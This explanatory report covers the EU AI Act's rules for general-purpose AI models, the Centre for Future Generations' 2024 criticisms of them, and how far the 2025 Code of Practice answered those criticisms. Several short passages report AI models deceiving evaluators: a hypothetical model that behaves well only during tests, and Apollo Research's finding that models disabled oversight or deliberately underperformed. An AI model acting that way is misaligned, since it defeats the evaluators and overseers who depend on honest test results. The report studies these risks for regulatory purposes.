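# Max Reddel and the Centre for Future Generations on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

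## What are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and who is Max Reddel?

Max Reddel is an AI governance researcher in Brussels. He worked for several years at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that advises European policymakers on new technologies, and became director of its Advanced AI programme. His time there overlapped with the making of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Part of the law covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

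Reddel joined CFG as a researcher in November 2022, according to *Announcing*, CFG's notice of his promotion to programme lead. His academic background covers AI, policy analysis, sociology, philosophy and cognitive science. Before CFG, he worked on decision-making under deep uncertainty at the Odyssean Institute and ran communications for the Swiss branch of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, according to CFG's biography *Max Reddel*. Outside CFG, he sits on the board of the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI governance, and makes forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. He also rates AI risks for an MIT project that polls experts over several rounds, and belongs to an expert coalition that advises the European Commission, which enforces the GPAI rules, on fairness between generations.

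Reddel no longer works at CFG. Its board moved the Advanced AI work into a separate foundation, Arq, which Reddel leads, according to CFG in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. In December 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, still listed him under CFG. That report, produced jointly by CFG and RAND Europe, covers how Europe should prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most mental work. By 11 June 2026 Arq was operating, with two of Reddel's former CFG colleagues on its staff. Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the background page to a scenario of European decline, lists Daan Juijn as Arq's director of research and Alex Petropoulos as its chief of staff.

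### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says the tech entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived it in 2021. It opened an office in Rotterdam in 2022 and its headquarters in Brussels in 2023. Documents from before late 2024 use its older name, the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). In CFG's *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*, its communications chief, Rowan Emslie, wrote that one reason for the change was that nobody remembers a four-letter initialism.

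CFG is funded by philanthropy. Its *Funding principles* names the Dreamery Foundation, part of Schuurman's own giving, and the Tanka Foundation as seed donors, and the Powoki Foundation as a source of general support. Dreamery has also backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties. CFG refuses "primary funding" from governments and corporations, which leaves room for smaller sums. It spent €7.28 million in 2025 against an income of €5.58 million and drew the rest from reserves, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CFG would like no single donor to supply most of its income, but its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) says this may take time.

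The same plan describes the Advanced AI programme's efforts as revolving around a "CERN for AI", a public international laboratory for frontier AI research modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. The programme also worked on the AI Act, but the Act was never its main focus. CFG's *Advanced AI* lists a team under Reddel in which Petropoulos, Bálint Pataki and Eva Behrens held the policy posts, Juijn covered "computational governance", Bengüsu Özcan and David Janků were researchers, and Aaron Maniam was a senior fellow. CFG's *Enforcement initiative* describes a separate project that tracks how authorities apply the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act.

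The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) answers EU consultations in its own name, and its staff publish articles under theirs. Neither is evidence of what Reddel thinks unless he signed it. After the split, CFG still lists advanced AI among its four subjects, with a new emphasis on how much autonomy AI systems should have, so a CFG statement from after Arq's launch may not come from Reddel's old team.

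### Why the Act covers models as well as applications

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. A system is what a person uses, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants, and the model is the trained component inside it. Most of the Act concerns systems and sorts them by use. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones in sensitive fields such as hiring and medical devices.

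Sorting AI systems by use works badly for general-purpose models, which are not built for any particular use. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no separate chapter for these models; negotiators added one later. To see the case for it, suppose a small software firm sells a hiring tool that runs on another company's model. The firm can write instructions for the model, filter its answers and perhaps train it a little further on its own examples, but it cannot see the original training data or reliably remove a bias or dangerous skill the model learned in training. Hundreds of other products may run on the same model and inherit the same fault. If the law bound only the makers of those products, it would hold them responsible for defects they cannot find or repair.

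Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles in the chain: providing the foundation model, fine-tuning it, integrating it into a product, and putting the product to use. The Act therefore places some duties on the model's provider and requires information to be passed to those further down the chain. A second reason for placing duties on the provider is that a model that can help someone break into computer networks is dangerous in any product, and no list of sensitive applications would cover that risk.

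In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued instead that the Act should regulate applications and leave the makers of foundation models to codes of conduct. They worried that binding rules would burden Europe's young AI companies. They had a fair point, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it, and most uses are harmless. The final law kept binding duties for models but made them fairly light for most providers, reserved the heavy ones for a small group, and left much of the practical detail to a code of practice.

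### Two classes of model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream systems. The "provider" is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

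Article 53 sets four main duties for every provider of such a model:

- Keep technical documentation on how the model was built and tested, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who have opted out of data mining.
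- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model falls into the stricter class.

The Act calls that class "GPAI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risks as dangers that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large, and can spread through the many products built on one model. Article 55 gives providers of these models additional duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it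 runs on against attack. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

A regulator needs some way to tell which models belong in the class, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Article 51 looks to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but capabilities are hard to measure and the measurements come late. So the Act adds a shortcut. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For a model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens, that gives

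6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is almost exactly at the line. The attraction of the measure is that a developer can work it out before training starts.

*EU AI Act Systemic Risk*, a guide by the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, cites April 2026 data from the research group Epoch AI as showing that 12 notable models were above the threshold. That count is probably too low, because Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 by mid-2025, some of them based on estimates.

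A provider whose model crosses the computation threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation as presenting systemic risks, based on criteria that include its benchmark performance and number of users. It can change the threshold as the technology develops, without revising the whole Act.

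### Enforcement, fines and the code of practice

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise GPAI models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and information. If these do not establish whether a provider complies, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. By contrast, the US and UK institutes that test models before release depend on the companies' cooperation, as Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropic donors, points out.

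Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the ceiling would be €3 billion. Grounds for a fine include breaking the substantive rules, refusing access for an evaluation, and supplying misleading information.

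A company cannot easily tell from a phrase like "assess and mitigate" what it has to do in practice. Article 56 addresses this with a code of practice, which the AI Office must encourage and help to draw up, and which must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The code is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

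Signing the code does not give a provider immunity, and the code ranks legally below the harmonised European standards that should eventually supplement it. A provider that complies with those standards is legally presumed to meet the duties they cover. The Commission may approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU, though Marcelin and Apraxine note that a committee of national experts could reject the act by qualified majority.

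The Act wanted the code ready by 2 May 2025. The independent experts who drafted it delivered the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The original timetable for GPAI models had three dates:

- 2 August 2025: the duties begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office can enforce them for new models.
- 2 August 2027: the AI Office can enforce them for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

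For the first year, providers of new models had legal duties, but the AI Office could not fine them. Later amendments to the Act moved other deadlines, but enforcement for GPAI models began on schedule. Heaton (2026) reports in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, a consultant's guide for small businesses, that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to several providers in late August 2026. The Commission asked about the security of their models, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

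Whether the AI Office will use the rest of its powers is less certain. The EU tells doubters that the law is strong enough because it forces companies to deal with risks under threat of huge fines or even bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). On the same day in October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and had given the job too few resources.

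## What did CFG think the rules lacked in 2024?

CFG published two detailed criticisms of the AI Act in 2024, before any of its rules applied. Neither carries Reddel's name. *The EU AI Act: Regulatory Exemplar or Cautionary Tale?*, the shorter of the two, is an article that Tech Policy Press published after the Council of the EU approved the Act on 21 May. CFG's copy names no author, so the article is evidence of CFG's position but not of any particular person's. *Advanced AI: Technical State of Play* is a longer report on computing power that Daan Juijn wrote for CFG. Juijn had earlier advised on the AI Act at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, according to CFG's biography *Daan Juijn*.

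CFG called the Act "a solid start" and praised the EU for regulating general-purpose models directly despite heavy lobbying. It repeated the common argument that companies building on a model cannot control it, and added that their products will probably multiply faster than any authority can inspect them.

It also backed the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it described as imperfect but the best classification available. The threshold in the American executive order of 2023 was ten times higher. Juijn explained why regulators like computation as a measure. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and power, and a company can count the operations it runs. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. By Juijn's figures, NVIDIA designed 80–95% of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90%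 of the most advanced ones.

Even so, CFG warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger" because its rules were unclear and its enforcers too weak. The complaint about unclear rules mainly concerned high-risk systems, whose technical standards were behind schedule. For general-purpose models, CFG worried more about who tests them, when, and whether the AI Office could check the results.

### Companies that test their own models

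Article 55 leaves companies to evaluate their own models and check their own cybersecurity. The AI Office can bring in outside experts later, but the Act does not require anyone outside the company to examine the model before training or release. CFG called this a loophole. Smuha (2025) made a similar criticism of the whole law in *The European Union's AI Act*, arguing that it leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight.

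CFG mainly argued that companies cannot evaluate these risks alone because there is no science of safe AI yet. But outside evaluators lack that science too, and they usually know less about the model than the people who built it. Juijn gave a stronger reason for outside evaluation. Competing companies have a growing incentive to cut corners on safety, and an outside evaluator has less to lose from a bad result.

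According to both texts, correcting problems after release would probably be enough for the models of 2024. Those models were fragile, could rarely carry out long tasks and, according to CFG, typically contained no information more dangerous than a Google search would turn up. Juijn pointed out that uncensored versions of fairly capable models were already circulating without causing mayhem. He also expected most companies to comply, because they would not want to lose the European market. The case for stricter rules therefore depended on what the next models could do.

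### When withdrawal comes too late

Juijn described a case in which the AI Office's last resort, taking a model off the market, would achieve nothing. A company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-4. It says the model is for research only, so on Juijn's reading it has nothing to report. Its security is poor, and near the end of training somebody steals the model's weights. The thief puts them on a file-sharing site, where people download copies and then retrain them to remove the safeguards, as happened within a day when Meta's Llama-1 leaked. The office cannot recall the copies and may never learn which company trained the model, so it may have nobody to hold liable.

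This is the most persuasive part of CFG's case, because it depends only on bad security and a capable model. Juijn's evidence for the bad security was weaker, consisting of two known leaks, of Llama-1 and a Mistral model, and remarks by insiders at American laboratories. Testing before release would also cover companies that deliberately publish their weights, which creates the same problem because published weights cannot be taken back either.

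Juijn's second example was a model that learns to deceive and to hide its deception during testing. He compared it to a learner who drives carefully during the exam and speeds afterward. Such a model could do large-scale harm within days if a company put it into products with billions of users. Outside testing is a less certain remedy here, because a model that can fool its developer may well fool outside testers too.

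CFG wanted the EU to make third-party evaluation compulsory. Before development, when there is no model to test, evaluators would assess whether the company's security was good enough and whether its plans for keeping the model under control were adequate for the capabilities it expected. They would then look for dangerous capabilities emerging during training, and test the model again before release. CFG argued that a company able to spend $100 million on training GPT-4 could afford this. That is probably true, but the money would not help much if there were too few people to hire.

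### Too few experts, and nobody looking ahead

Juijn wrote that technical staff at the large AI companies typically earned more than $400,000 a year, while similar jobs at the AI Office paid €50,000 to €60,000. He also roughly estimated that if the office hired 20 technology specialists and half of them worked on other things, such as the code of practice, ten would be left to supervise more than 100 models with systemic risk by 2026.

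The office had 140 employees in 2024, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, more than the roughly 100 that Juijn expected it to hire by the end of 2025. But they included lawyers, economists, policy staff and administrative assistants. Juijn noted that only about 10% of staff at Europe's data protection authorities were technology specialists. At that rate, the office would have had 14 such specialists.

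CFG also thought the new office looked like existing Commission units under a new name, and the consultancy Publyon described it as a reshuffle of an existing directorate. CFG would have preferred something closer to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had attracted strong technical staff by working more like a start-up. CFG was willing to accept large pay gaps inside the Commission to hire the right people, and it suggested drawing on expertise from universities, civil society and the young AI testing industry.

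Two other CFG authors, Maria Koomen and Raegan MacDonald, warned in *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation* that a complaint against OpenAI under EU data protection law could take ten years if it moved as slowly as Max Schrems's 2013 complaint against Facebook. AI changes every few months, so a ruling that late would be nearly useless.

While the office was short-staffed, Juijn wanted it to start with the models that had used the most computation and check the others only lightly. He admitted this was far from ideal, because a smaller model can still do a lot of harm in a product that millions of people use.

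Both texts also called for a foresight unit inside the AI Office. None of the five units Publyon listed had that job. The unit would project how much computation companies were likely to use, work with outside experts to predict what the resulting models might do, and help the office plan its hiring. Juijn gave the example of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He wanted officials to identify where the Act would fall short on agents before companies were selling good ones. If it was too late to add foresight as a formal task, he suggested including it in the office's existing duty to monitor AI markets.

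Juijn argued that the EU had needed to rework the Act after general-purpose models took off because it had not seen them coming. Uuk draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, arguing that the institutions noticed a major change and adapted the law in time. Both readings are fair, but the negotiators were lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still a draft, because changing a law already in force is much slower.

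### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Juijn cited data from Epoch AI showing that the computation used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. Rounding down to fourfold, the time t in years for a tenfold rise is given by

4^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

If the largest models are right at the threshold today, in 20 months they will be at ten times the threshold but have the same legal duties.

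Developers also keep finding more efficient training methods, so new models below the threshold can match older ones above it. Juijn's figures implied that a model of a given quality needed about a third as much computation each year as it had the year before. The table combines the two trends, starting from a year in which the largest training run is exactly at the threshold.

| Years later | Largest training run (FLOP) | Needed to match the original model (FLOP) |
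|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the strictest class would include models trained with 64 times as much computation as the ones it was written for. It would also exclude new models as capable as the original ones, unless the Commission designated them individually.

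Juijn did not expect these trends to continue forever. He estimated that keeping up the pace until 2030 could require more than 25 times the 2023 output of AI chips, and that developers might run out of high-quality text during 2026. Slower growth would delay the problem, but if training runs doubled in size each year, they would still grow tenfold in a little over three years.

Replacing the law's numbers with terms that do not depend on any technology may not be enough. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* (2025) argues that neutral wording does not by itself make a law last. A specific number that officials update regularly may hold up better than vague wording that nobody revisits. The Commission can already change the 10^25 threshold, but doing so would not create the new duties that Juijn wanted for the models at the top.

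### A third class of model

Juijn proposed adding a class for models with "severe systemic risk". The law would presume that a model belonged in it if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and nobody had properly assessed its risks beforehand. The Commission could add a model below that threshold if it was as capable as the first models above it, and could raise the threshold if progress slowed or society became better at coping. The article called for similar safeguards but did not propose a third class.

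Juijn calculated that the 10^26 threshold would cover only companies with clusters of about 30,000 NVIDIA H100 chips or more, costing over $500 million. His numbers are plausible. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them need about 97 days to reach 10^26 operations, roughly the length of a large training run.

For these models he suggested the outside evaluations described above, and stationing AI Office staff at the company during training to test intermediate versions of the model. He said these were options that needed further analysis and that the threshold was open to debate. He thought the code of practice could include some of the new safeguards until the EU could amend the law.

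The main technical objection is that computation is only a rough guide to risk. Juijn largely agreed, noting that developers can expect a larger training run to produce a more capable model but cannot reliably predict which skills will improve. The link between computation and capability has since weakened. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found better returns in other kinds of training. This is a serious problem if the threshold is supposed to measure danger, but less so if it only determines which companies get a closer look. There are also few alternatives to computation for a rule that applies before training, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

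A new class would also create legal uncertainty, which CFG had criticised elsewhere in the Act. Juijn was proposing to amend the law before companies had any experience of complying with it. His class would directly affect only a handful of companies, but any delay would affect the thousands of businesses that build on their models. A harder legal question is how the EU could inspect a training run in the United States for a model that might never be sold in Europe, since the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market.

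The growth calculation is also a problem for his threshold. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and at the rate he cited, training runs would grow more than sixtyfold in that time. A 10^26 threshold drafted in 2024 could have been out of date by the time it applied. He allowed for raising it, but it would have needed regular updates to keep the class as small as he intended.

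The shortage of evaluators is probably the strongest practical objection. Juijn estimated that only about 300 people in the world worked on technical AI safety, and the AI companies, the AI Office and the outside evaluators would all be trying to hire them. His partial answer was for the EU to use its public supercomputers for safety and evaluation research instead of trying to catch up with the American companies. This research would train more of the people the EU needed, but that would take years, so a strict requirement in 2024 would have meant either long queues or superficial checks.

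Juijn's last proposal was that governments jointly monitor very large training runs. Each government would require companies to report planned or ongoing runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the location and owner of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The governments would share only the main findings. Juijn wanted to begin with the United States, where most of the companies are, and copy the reporting rules in the American executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the plan.

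### How the predictions turned out

CFG was right about the direction of AI but too early on some of the dates. The article repeated a rumour that GPT-5 would arrive by the end of 2024. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Juijn had predicted, more carefully, that somebody would release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before those duties started. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI did so with Grok 3 in February 2025.

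The models of 2024 seemed manageable because of weaknesses that have since largely disappeared. Models now plan and carry out long software tasks with little supervision. CFG had also warned about automated cyber-attacks, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

There is now also some evidence for Juijn's worry about deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research found that several leading models would deceive their developers in tests designed to encourage this, for example by disabling oversight or deliberately scoring badly. The tests were artificial, so it is hard to tell from them how often models do this in ordinary use.

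Other predictions look too high. Juijn predicted more than 100 new systemic-risk models in 2026, though he warned that the number could be much smaller. Epoch AI had identified only about 30 in total by mid-2025. CFG also thought systems released in 2025 or 2026 could transform the global economy. AI has changed software work a great deal, but most of the economy much less.

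## How far did the Code of Practice answer CFG's criticisms?

The Code of Practice includes part of what CFG asked for in 2024. Companies that sign it normally have to let outsiders test their most advanced models before release, and have to protect those models from theft while they are still in training. But the Code has no stricter class for the largest models and no outside check before training starts, and each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

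In its 2024 article, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) predicted that the codes of practice would "rely entirely on self-reported risk mitigation". Juijn was more hopeful in his CFG report. He saw the codes as a place for temporary safeguards on the largest models, and wanted them to draw on common standards for how companies measure the computation used in training. Both texts came out before the drafting began, and there is no known public record of CFG or Reddel contributing to the Code later.

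### How the experts drafted the Code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission. The experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on GPAI models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them, and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake chaired the group on how companies govern them.

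The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second in December. The third followed on 11 March 2025, and stakeholders had until 30 March to comment, according to the consumer organisation BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). The experts delivered the final text on 10 July.

The final Code is shorter than the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), with ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk instead of 16. Less was cut than these numbers suggest, because some of the material moved into other commitments and the appendices. The rules on outside evaluators, for example, are now in an appendix.

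### Objections from industry and Parliament

Technology companies objected that the experts were inventing duties. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), the first draft did contain obligations that are not in the AI Act. In March 2025 CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the final version as an attempt to address such criticism.

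The companies had a good legal argument against requiring outside testing. Article 55 does not require it, which CFG had complained about, and the Act's preamble mentions it only as an option. The experts could reply that Article 55 calls for evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and that several leading companies were already bringing in outside testers.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act had the opposite complaint. In March 2025 they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, because the third draft had made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said the negotiators had never intended this, and that providers of the most powerful models had to assess and reduce such risks.

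Civil society groups made a similar case in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025). They argued that providers must deal with every systemic risk, even if the law also makes someone else responsible for it. They said a list that included loss of control but left out risks to rights could mislead companies about the dangers of their own models.

The final text went about halfway to meeting these objections. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and assess any they judge to be systemic.

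Companies must now consider fundamental rights, but they may conclude that there is nothing to assess. Discrimination, for example, may often fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, because much weaker models discriminate too. The four compulsory risks are closer to CFG's main concerns in 2024, which were misuse and large-scale accidents.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code just before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had committed to signing by 30 July, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission then published a full list of signatories, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, noted in *European Commission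 publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). The list also included Amazon and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright. No leading Chinese developer signed.

Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025. He said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back both advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it.

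The complaint about scope has some basis, at least for outside testing. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Article 55 still applies to Meta and is much vaguer than the Code. Refusing to sign the Code left Meta free to argue that it can comply with the law by doing less than the Code requires.

### Testing by outside evaluators

The rules that matter most for CFG's criticisms are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The company must test the model and also have independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk.

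The chapter defines independence fairly strictly. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control their conclusions. They also need enough access to test the model properly, which can include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with most of its safeguards removed, depending on the test. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is useful because an evaluator who gets the model a few days before launch cannot find much.

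One of two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This is sensible for a smaller version of an existing model. But any model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as the reference, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore count as safe without having gone through the full assessment.

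The other exception applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The experts needed some such rule because evaluators are scarce, as Juijn had pointed out. Companies could still use it to easily avoid the requirement, since they judge who is qualified. The AI Office would have to check how hard they looked.

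Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. CFG had not asked for this in 2024, but it may prove one of the more useful parts of the chapter, because researchers often find problems that nobody noticed before launch.

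The chapter also covers Juijn's example of a model that hides its bad behaviour during tests. It requires companies to use methods that make a model less likely to deceive its evaluators, including by deliberately underperforming. No known method does this reliably, which limits how well the rule can work.

Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the requirement for outside evaluation answers the old complaint that companies evaluate themselves. The requirement has also become a standard for assessing companies that did not sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared it with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

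### Protecting model weights

CFG's strongest example in 2024 was the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To protect unreleased weights, the Code requires signatories to keep a register of every device and location where they are stored, encrypt them, limit who can access them and set up alerts for attempts to copy them to unmanaged devices. Signatories must also vet staff who have access, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems.

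These protections apply throughout a model's life, including training, although a company can phase them in as the model becomes more capable. They end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

Each company must state which attackers it is protecting against. The minimum includes insiders and a criminal group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code does not name state hackers, but it requires companies to cover any other attackers they expect, and a leading AI company could hardly claim that it does not expect attacks from foreign governments.

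The Code's weak point is independent verification. CFG wanted outsiders to review a company's security before development, but the Code requires independent security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company is likely to be the first to judge whether it is.

As Papadatos pointed out, the Code also does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. Juijn's stolen model was one such research model. If a company later sells such a model, the Code applies to its development as well, but by then the weights may already have been stolen.

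### Risk tiers and forecasts

Signatories must decide in advance what they would consider too dangerous. For each of the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A tier for cyber-attacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The company must describe the protections it would need at each tier, and it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

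Papadatos considered this a clear improvement on company practice in 2025. No company's safety policy then covered all four risks comprehensively, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended to compare test results with capability thresholds, whereas the Code requires them to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

But each company chooses its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. Papadatos contrasted this with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for AI, so leaving the tiers to companies was probably unavoidable in 2025. Still, it means two companies could both follow the Code while releasing equally dangerous models under very different standards.

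Companies also use the tiers for forecasting. If a company's best model has reached the second of its four cyber tiers, for example, the company must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond that tier. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company includes the estimate in its safety framework, which it sends unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the framework. Before each release, the company must also tell the office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

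This gives the AI Office some of the early warning that CFG wanted from a foresight unit. The Office may even be better informed than such a unit would have been, because companies know things about their unreleased models that outside forecasters don't. But a company that forecasts a dangerous capability in the near future can expect questions about whether its safeguards will be ready, so it has a reason to name a later date or a very wide range. The chapter doesn't penalise poor forecasts.

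Companies may base their estimates on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other providers, and in 2026 a taskforce of the Code's signatories worked on risk forecasting. Pooling forecasts should help with honest mistakes, since one company may notice what another has missed, but it will not help much with a bias they all share. To detect a shared bias, the AI Office needs its own forecasters, or independent ones, so that it can compare their dates with the companies'.

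### The Code against CFG's demands

The table compares the final chapter with what CFG and Juijn asked for in 2024. The rules in the middle column bind only companies that have signed the Code.

| Demand in 2024 | What the Code requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside evaluation before release | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | Partly met |
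| Outside review of security and control plans before development | No review before development; outside security reviews only where in-house expertise is inadequate (Appendix 4.5) | Not met |
| Outside testing for dangerous capabilities during training | The company runs lighter tests at points it chooses (Measure 1.2) | Partly met |
| Security good enough to stop theft before release | Detailed protection of weights, including during training (Commitment 6, Appendix 4) | Met |
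| A stricter class above 10^26 FLOP | No extra class; companies set their own capability tiers (Measure 4.1) | Not met |
| A foresight unit in the AI Office | No unit, but companies forecast when they will pass their next tier (Measure 1.1) | Partly met |

Two of these demands were outside the experts' power. A code of practice explains duties already in the Act, so it could not create a new legal class or reorganise the AI Office.

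The experts had more freedom to add checks before development. A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. The framework can therefore exist before training ends, or even before it starts, and the experts could have asked for an outside review at that point. Industry fought hard against outside testing before release, so an earlier check would have been difficult to get adopted and might have led some companies not to sign.

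CFG was too pessimistic in predicting that the codes would rely entirely on self-reporting. The AI Office now receives outside evaluators' reports along with the company's own, as far as confidentiality allows, and the Commission has begun asking providers about external evaluation. But CFG wanted outside evaluation to be compulsory, and the Code is voluntary. Meta has no duty to follow its rule on evaluators, and a signatory that finds the rule too expensive can leave.

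## Should the rules be delayed or simplified, and what should be kept?

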